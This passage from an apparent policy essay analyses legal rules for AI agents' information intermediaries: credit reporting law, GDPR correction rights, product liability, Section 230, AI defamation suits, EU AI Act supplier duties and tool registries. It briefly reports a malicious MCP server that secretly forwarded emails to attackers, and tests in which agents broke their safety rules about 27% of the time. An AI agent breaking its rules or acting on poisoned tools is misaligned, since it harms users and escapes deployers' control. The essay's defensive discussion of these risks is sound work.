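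The Act offers some protection against frivolous disputes. A bureau can reject a dispute as frivolous if it explains why within five business days, and furnishers need not investigate disputes that credit repair companies send to them directly. But the rule that bureaus must delete items they can't verify helps anyone whose bad record comes from a source that doesn't answer. Suppose firms dispute 100 records, of which 40 are false and 60 true, and sources answer 70% of the disputes in each group, always correctly. Deleting every unverified record removes all 40 false ones, along with 18 true ones. If the service deletes only the records that a source confirms are false and marks the unanswered ones as disputed, it removes 28 false records and flags 30, of which 12 are false.

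Deleting disputed information when its source doesn't reply makes sense for a credit bureau, because furnishers deal with the bureau regularly and can be expected to answer. For web pages, flagging the dispute seems the better default. A newspaper that doesn't reply to a search company has not conceded that its story is wrong, and the public has an interest in reading the story.

### Services the Act may already cover

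A company can legally be a credit bureau without calling itself one. The Act applies to anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply consumer reports to others. In 2012 the people-search website Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had sold profiles, compiled partly from social networks, to employers without following the Act. Spokeo had prohibited customers from using the profiles for hiring in its terms, but the FTC alleged that the company had marketed them to recruiters.

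When an agent screens a tenant, how the Act applies therefore depends on what each service does. A tenant-screening company that offers its reports through MCP remains covered, and the landlord must still have a permissible purpose and send the adverse-action notice. A general search service is probably not covered, because it doesn't collect pages to judge tenants. A context provider that compiled notes on applicants from many landlords and sold them to others would come close to meeting the Act's definition of a consumer reporting agency.

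One existing duty applies even when no credit bureau is involved. If a lender refuses someone a personal loan because of information from another outside source, section 1681m(b) requires the lender to tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask what kind of information it was. A lender whose agent relied on a web page seems to have this duty already, and to comply it would need to know which page the agent used. The provision covers consumer credit but not jobs or tenancies.

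The CFPB tried to apply the Act more widely. In an October 2024 circular, it concluded that a company could be covered if it collected data about people to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. In December 2024, it proposed a rule that would have treated many data brokers selling sensitive information as consumer reporting agencies. After the change of administration, it withdrew the proposal and earlier guidance on credit reporting, as Goodwin notes.

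The question is now before a court. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They allege in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* that Eightfold combines their applications with outside data, including social media profiles, and that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before a human looks at them. Applicants can't see or correct their scores. If the scores are consumer reports, Eightfold must give applicants most of the rights described above.

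Eightfold denies this and says it does not "scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. The case moved to a federal court in California (Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026)), where Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it in April. Eightfold argues that it sells software that employers use to analyse, for their own internal use, information that applicants provide (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should decide whether a law from 1970 covers such tools. The question was still open at the start of October, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

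Whether the Act applies may depend largely on where the data comes from. An employer that runs a program on its own applicants' CVs seems to be doing its own reading. A vendor that adds facts from elsewhere looks more like a bureau, and so would an intermediary that gave an employer's agent a compiled profile of each applicant. A ruling for Eightfold on the internal-use argument could let such services avoid the Act by selling their reports as software.

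State laws may fill part of the gap. Colorado, for example, has replaced its original AI law with one that has narrower notice and disclosure duties and takes effect in January 2027 (Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*).

### Correction rights in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly any organisation that processes information about an identifiable person, whatever the purpose, so a retrieval service or memory provider can't escape it by showing that it isn't a credit bureau. People can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected, normally within a month. While an organisation checks a disputed item, the person can have its use restricted, which would keep it out of screenings during the investigation. The organisation must also pass corrections on to everyone who received the data, with no six-month limit, unless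 this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The EU's Court of Justice has applied these rights to scores and to search. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The company that calculates the score then has duties even though the lender refuses the loan. In a 2022 case against Google, the Court held that a search engine must remove a result about a person if that person provides evidence that the page is manifestly inaccurate. The search engine does not have to investigate the facts itself. This makes a true report harder to suppress than under a rule that requires deleting whatever nobody verifies.

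A 2019 judgment, *GC and Others v CNIL*, comes closest to Aldway's problem. It concerned search results about people who had faced criminal proceedings. The Court held that even when a search engine may keep showing an old report, it must on request reorder the results to reflect the current legal position, with pages about the later outcome first. Under that rule, the dismissal notice would move from ninth place to the top. But the GDPR protects people, not companies, so Aldway could rely on the rule only if the results also identified a person, such as an owner the foundry was named after.

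## Who is liable, and who should set the rules

Correction rights can stop a false record from spreading, but they rarely provide compensation for the harm it has already done. Liability law determines who must pay, and much of it predates AI agents.

Suppose the pump manufacturer uses an agent to set up equipment tests. The agent searches for the pressure limit of a valve, and the retrieval service returns a page from a trade website that gives 160 bar instead of the correct 16. The agent sets the test rig to 100 bar and the valve bursts. This injures a visiting technician, destroys the €30,000 rig, and delays an order at a cost of €40,000. The table shows the main argument for and against holding each possible defendant liable.

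| Defendant | Why it might be liable | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher (the trade website) | It published the wrong figure | It owes no duty of care to everyone who reads its pages |
| Intermediary (the retrieval service) | It chose the page and showed only a snippet | Somebody else wrote the figure |
| Model developer | Its model acted on one unchecked source | The deployer chose the task and connected the rig |
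| Deployer (the manufacturer) | It let an agent control dangerous equipment | It reasonably relied on its suppliers |

### The deployer and its contracts

The technician would probably sue the manufacturer first. In a negligence case, the court would ask whether a careful company would let an agent set a dangerous pressure based on one web page. In California, the manufacturer could not argue that the agent caused the harm autonomously. A state law, AB 316, has barred that defense since January 2026 for defendants who developed, modified or used the AI system. The manufacturer could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shares the fault, for example by pointing to the trade website's error.

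The manufacturer would then try to recover its losses from its suppliers, but their contracts make this difficult. Under its terms, the official MCP Registry offers its data "as is", does not guarantee that listings are accurate or servers are safe, and advises users to evaluate each server themselves. Google's general terms for US users, as of May 2024, exclude lost profits and cap Google's total liability at $200 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. At DeepSeek's price, 10,000 searches a year cost $7.50, so under a cap like Google's the manufacturer could recover at most $200 of its €70,000 loss.

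OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 tell users not to treat answers as their only source of truth, and forbid using output about a person for decisions with a legal or material impact on that person, such as hiring or credit. A deployer that ignores such a term weakens its own claim. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one usually has to accept the standard contract.

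These contracts don't bind the technician, who never signed them. The technician could therefore still sue the suppliers directly.

### EU product liability

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament, and older products remain under a 1985 directive.

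The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. An agent is therefore a product, and its developer is a manufacturer. A company that builds an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the pump company could be liable in that role too.

A retrieval service can be part of the product. The Directive covers "related services", which are digital services without which a product can't perform one of its functions. It gives the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. A related service counts as a component if the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. If that component is defective, its supplier and the product's manufacturer can each be liable for all of the damage.

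Merely making a connection technically possible, or recommending certain brands, does not count as agreement. So an agent's developer would probably be liable for a search service that it built into the agent, but not for an MCP server that a user found and connected. Under this rule, a developer that carefully chooses suppliers for its users takes on more liability than one that leaves the choice to them.

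The Directive also excludes information from the definition of a product, which makes the valve case hard to classify. The fault would lie in the service if it dropped a decimal point while preparing the snippet, but would seem to lie in the information if the service accurately passed on the website's mistake. Wrong traffic data is also information, though, and the Directive covers the service that supplies it, so courts will have to decide when wrong information counts as a defect in the service. The technician might do better to argue that the agent itself was defective because it set a dangerous pressure without checking a second source.

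The types of damage covered are narrow:

- Death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm.
- Damage to property, unless people use it only for professional purposes.
- Loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so the technician could recover for the injury, but the manufacturer could not recover anything for its rig or its delayed order. Aldway would get nothing for a lost contract either, because the Directive excludes pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or property damage). Most of the harm that intermediaries are likely to do through purchasing agents is pure economic loss, which is still covered by contracts and national negligence law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove.

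For injured people, the rules on evidence may matter as much as the definition of a product. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, and the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply. If the case is too technically complex to prove in the ordinary way, showing that a defect was likely can be enough. A service that never kept logs has none to disclose, but the court can also presume a defect if the product could not keep logs that the law required. A legal duty to log would therefore help claimants even against services that ignore it. A contract cannot exclude or limit this liability to the injured person.

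### Flight charts and a mushroom guide

For decades, American courts have been deciding when information counts as a product. The best-known cases concern Jeppesen, a company that turned the US government's written landing procedures into charts for pilots. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided all three cases below.

*Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from a 1964 plane crash near Las Vegas that killed all 29 people on board. The numbers on a Jeppesen chart were correct, but two of its drawings had different scales, and pilots were used to Jeppesen charts on which the scales matched. The court upheld the finding that the chart was a defective product because the way it presented accurate data made it dangerous.

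*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) concerned a crash in Alaska that killed six people. The government's procedure was faulty, and Jeppesen argued that it had only reproduced it. The court held Jeppesen liable anyway because it had converted the text into a chart and sold the chart as its own product.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) reached the opposite result. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate poisonous mushrooms, and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It compared flight charts to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and the book to instructions for using a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to work as designed could count as a product.

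On this reasoning, the trade website resembles the mushroom guide's publisher and would probably escape liability. A tool that returns a labelled field such as "maximum pressure: 160 bar" for an agent to use directly looks more like a chart. A retrieval service that returns whole pages is more like the book, but one that summarizes pages itself does something similar to what Jeppesen did, and after *Brocklesby* it might not be able to blame its source. This is a problem for registries, because structured fields make agents' choices more accurate but could expose whoever supplies them to more liability.

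These decisions concern human readers, and other courts need not follow them. American product law also generally excludes purely financial losses, so even a favourable ruling would help the technician more than the manufacturer.

### Section 230

A US retrieval service has a further defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Reason gives the example of a defamatory Facebook post, for which the user, not Meta, is responsible. A service that returns a link to the trade website's page and an exact excerpt would probably be protected if the technician sued over the wrong figure.

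The protection weakens when a service helps create the content. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling against LiveRamp, a data company whose marketplace sold profiles of individuals. The court treated LiveRamp as a provider of the profiles because it was at least partly responsible for developing them. A context provider that compiles notes about suppliers could face the same argument.

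A case about EZ Lynk, which runs a type of app store for modifying vehicles, is more relevant to tool registries. The US government alleges that drivers used EZ Lynk's system to defeat emissions controls. In August 2025 a federal appeals court let the case continue because the government had alleged that EZ Lynk materially contributed to the software. A registry that only displays providers' listings faces less legal risk than one that helps write or test the tools.

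It is less clear whether Section 230 covers ranking. Courts have usually treated ranking as part of publishing other people's material, but in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and therefore outside Section 230. The court relied on the *Moody* decision, which treats some content selection as expression. An operator that claims free-speech protection for its ranking may therefore find it harder to argue that the ranking is somebody else's information.

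Courts have also allowed claims about a service's own conduct. In a ruling reproduced in Meta's *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026), the highest court in Massachusetts let the state sue Meta over features that allegedly induced children to use its platform compulsively, and over allegedly misleading statements about safety. By analogy, a claim that a marketplace concealed payments for its top spot should survive, because it concerns the marketplace's conduct rather than the content of a listing.

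AI-written answers probably get the least protection. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that Section 230 covers links and excerpts but not new statements, and notes that no court had explicitly extended it to generative AI output. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law, takes a similar view. But using AI doesn't automatically remove the protection. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a California ruling that protected X when it used AI to moderate posts, but also two others in which Meta's use of AI to enhance advertisements might fall outside Section 230. By July 2026 courts had become more reluctant to dismiss such cases early, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

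### Defamation by an AI answer

A firm that loses business because of a false statement can sue for defamation, even though it can't use EU product liability law. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has sued Google over statements in AI Overviews. According to Daily Journal, the company alleges that the answers contained claims found nowhere else on the internet and cited pages that didn't include them. If an assistant falsely wrote that Aldway was insolvent, Aldway would have a similar case against the assistant's developer.

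The activist Robby Starbuck is also suing Google, alleging that its Bard chatbot falsely accused him of serious crimes. In July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. The ruling lets Starbuck seek evidence from Google but doesn't establish that Google is liable.

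OpenAI won an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), brought in Georgia by a radio host about whom ChatGPT had invented a fraud allegation. The court reasoned that the journalist who received the answer had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon established that the allegation was false. This reasoning fits agents poorly, because a buyer may see only a recommendation, without the warning or the statement that led to it. It is also unclear whether a false statement that no human reads has been "published", as defamation law requires.

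In May 2026, a Munich court went further than the American courts by holding Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, which it did not treat as protected search results (Zeller, *German Court Rules That Google Is Liable for False Statements*). The ruling is preliminary, and Google is challenging it (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

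None of these cases would help Aldway with the lawsuit report that outranked the dismissal notice, because both pages were accurate. Aldway would have to show that the selection implied something false, and that the service, not just the publisher, was responsible for the implication.

### Supplier agreements under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act tries to assign responsibilities before anyone is harmed. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies tools, services, components or models for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

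The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, making breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The amendment also postponed the duty, which now applies from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and consumer credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2027 date would apply to an agent that screens job applicants. Screening a foundry is not on the high-risk list, so the manufacturer would not need such an agreement with its search service.

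Even for a hiring agent, it is unclear whether Article 25(4) covers a search service that the agent calls while running. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) points out that the service may not know that a high-risk system is using it. The open-source exemption may not help either, since a search service can be free to use without having an open-source licence. Schnurr recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would then obtain what it needed from its own suppliers. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the project, though Schnurr is solely responsible for its conclusions.

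Schnurr's proposal would avoid thousands of separate agreements, and it fits AI search, where resellers sit between the index and the agent. But the information could stop at the first reseller that has made no commitment to the next company in the chain. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) contains little about these upstream arrangements and wants regulators to clarify them.

He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had marketed their service for such uses or knowingly accepted them. If most search services ruled out these uses, careful providers would have fewer to choose from, and careless ones might use the services anyway. His test for what a supplier must disclose seems sounder. The more an input affects the system's risks, the more the provider may ask about it. A search service that supplies most of an applicant's profile would have to explain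 more than a service that supplies the date.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides duties according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. In the valve case, these principles make the manufacturer mainly responsible, because it controlled the rig and could foresee the danger. Under the same principles, the retrieval service would be responsible if it had garbled the number or sold its results as engineering data. Neither result depends on who has the most money or is easiest to sue, although injured people often have to choose a defendant on that basis.

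### Five possible rule-makers

Liability works slowly and only helps people who know that something went wrong, so someone also has to decide in advance what intermediaries must disclose, record and correct. The table compares five candidates for setting these rules.

| Rule-maker | What it can see | Its incentive | Its reach | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developers | What their agents search for, read and choose | Good answers, low costs and sales of their own products | Everyone who uses their agents | They favour their own indexes and tools |
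| Registry operators | Listings, versions and sometimes downloads | More tools and more users | Everyone who finds tools through them | They sell or reserve the best places |
| Standards bodies | Technical formats, but little about actual use | Wide adoption | Every company that adopts the standard | Their largest members write rules that suit themselves |
| Large deployers | Their own agents' traffic and losses | Fewer mistakes in their own business | One company and its suppliers | They shut out small providers |
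| Public regulators | Little at first, but they can demand records | Public protection, under political pressure | Every company in one jurisdiction | Governments influence what agents read |

Agent developers could act fastest. A developer that buys billions of searches can refuse any supplier that won't label paid results or keep logs, and its decision takes effect for all its users at once. But the developer may also compete with the supplier, and it can easily withdraw information it has provided, as OpenAI did when it removed the supplier labels from ChatGPT's data.

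The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, is better placed to define common formats. It could add a payment disclosure field to tool listings, so that every host would read it the same way. But its leading members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which also build agents, indexes or registries. A standards body also cannot inspect a marketplace's accounts to check whether the payment field is accurate.

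A regulator can inspect the accounts, and it is the only one of the five with a duty to people and firms outside the market, such as Aldway, which buys nothing from the other four. But it may lack expertise, and a rule written around today's search results could be out of date within a year.

The most workable division seems to be that law sets the duties, standards bodies define the formats, and developers and deployers apply them. A law might require services to disclose payments and keep sealed logs without specifying the file format. But the legal duties have to come first for anything intermediaries would prefer to hide.

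### Private and federated registries

Large deployers can protect themselves without waiting for a law. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) recommends private registries, which list only servers the company has checked, and gateways through which every tool call must pass. Its three authors all work for companies that sell security or compliance products. The paper describes an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly sent a copy of every email to attackers. It also warns that users may mistake a listing in the official MCP Registry for approval.

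Microsoft similarly argues for using program code to check tool calls. In its internal tests, agents whose only safeguard was written safety instructions broke the rules about 27% of the time. Its toolkit scans tool descriptions before the model reads them and checks each call against the company's policy. But it doesn't yet detect harmful sequences of calls that are each allowed individually.

Many small companies cannot afford this approach. A private registry also repeats the original problem inside the company, since its administrators decide which tools every employee's agent can find. But these administrators at least answer to the same management as the people harmed by a bad choice.

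Tools that many companies share can be listed in one central registry or in a federation of several. A central registry gives providers one place to publish and can remove a malicious tool for everyone at once, but it can also exclude an honest provider from the whole market by mistake. In a federation, a provider that one registry rejects can apply to another, but removals take longer to reach everyone. If each of ten registries independently has a 95% chance of removing a malicious tool within a day, the chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

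In *The Federation Aspect MCP Needs*, Lane (2026) argues for leaving servers with their owners and building a shared index of them. He objects that a central server would become a bottleneck and would have to describe tools it doesn't control. Lane runs APIs.io, one such index. In his example, an agent facing dozens of servers queries the index once and gets back the three relevant tools. Whoever runs the index chooses those three, so even when the servers are federated, one operator controls which tools agents find unless there are several indexes.

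The official MCP Registry, with its basic list and separate downstream marketplaces, comes close to a workable compromise. This design can limit anyone's power only if hosts let deployers change marketplaces easily and security warnings pass quickly from the basic list to every marketplace.

### Public and non-profit indexes

A public web index would offer a similar separation for search. The non-profit Common Crawl has published free web archives since 2008. They are useful for research and training models, but they are periodic snapshots, so an agent could not rely on them for a recent court notice. In 2025 the EU-funded OpenWebSearch.eu project opened a pilot version of an Open Web Index, which other organisations can use to build search services. The European search companies Ecosia and Qwant are jointly building a commercial index for similar reasons.

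A public index would mainly make it cheaper to start a search service. Five services that rank the same public index differently would give agents more choice than five resellers of Google's results. All five would still miss any page the index lacked, so a public index would work best alongside private ones. Auditors could also use the public index to check whether a page was available on the web when a private service failed to return it.

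Money is the largest obstacle to a public index. OpenAI's witness expected the company's own index to take years to build even with access to Google's data, and a public project has far less to spend than OpenAI. If a government funds the index, the ministry that pays for it could press the operator to remove embarrassing pages. An independent board and published removal decisions would reduce that risk. So would letting anyone copy the index, since removed pages would survive in earlier copies.

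### The gatekeeper objection

Any scheme that certifies what agents may read gives the certifier the same power that the scheme is meant to control. A body that could label the trade website unreliable could do the same to a newspaper. Agents would apply its decision automatically in every search, and few users would notice. A corrupt or mistaken certifier could do more damage than one biased search service, because deployers could not escape it by changing services.

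Credit rating agencies show how official approval can entrench a few firms. In 1975 US regulators began to base financial rules for brokers on ratings from agencies they recognised. Investors then needed those agencies' ratings for legal reasons as well as for their accuracy, and for decades regulators recognised only a handful of agencies.

China's planned identity system for agents shows both the appeal and the limits of state control. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a harmed person has no legal remedy unless an agent's action can be reliably traced to a legally identifiable person or company. In the system it describes, the police ministry knows each person's identity and a second agency knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, so neither can identify an agent's owner alone. He, Shan and colleagues work for organisations involved in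 the system, and they acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can combine the records. Dividing a certifier's powers between two bodies would similarly achieve little if the same government or company controlled both.

Compliance costs can also strengthen the largest intermediaries. A €200,000 audit would cost a search company with €1 billion in annual revenue 0.02% of that revenue, but it would cost one with €1 million 20%. The GDPR provides some evidence of this effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors in the week after the law took effect. The websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of these changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising.

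### Four ways to limit the gatekeeper

One reply is to regulate process but not content. A regulator could require a service to disclose payments, keep logs and answer disputes, without deciding which page should rank first. This removes most of the danger of censorship. It does not prevent all harm, because a service can follow every procedure and still rank pages badly. That limitation seems acceptable for general web search, where people disagree about what is relevant. For a narrow product such as an insolvency database, a regulator can reasonably test accuracy as well.

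Size thresholds address the cost. The Digital Services Act counts users, but thresholds for intermediaries should count agent requests. Small services can still do serious harm. A credit-check tool with only fifty customers could deprive Aldway of most of its business if those customers were the largest buyers of castings. Cheap duties, such as disclosing payments and correcting false records, should apply to everyone, and only expensive ones, such as annual audits, should depend on size.

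If there were several certifiers, deployers could leave a bad one. Web certificates work somewhat like this, and browser makers stopped accepting certificates from DigiNotar after it was hacked. But if the companies seeking approval choose the certifier, competition can reward leniency, as it did among credit rating agencies. Certifiers should therefore be accountable to deployers, or a regulator should assign certifiers to intermediaries.

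The last safeguard is a right to appeal to someone other than the body that made the decision. The Digital Services Act lets users take disputes over a platform's moderation decisions to certified outside bodies, whose rulings don't bind the platform. A tool provider removed from a registry would need a faster and stronger remedy, because its income stops the same day. The registry could keep a suspected tool hidden during an urgent security review but should have to give its reasons and reach a decision within a fixed number of days. A firm can't appeal an exclusion it never learns about, so a service would also have to notify the excluded firms it can identify.
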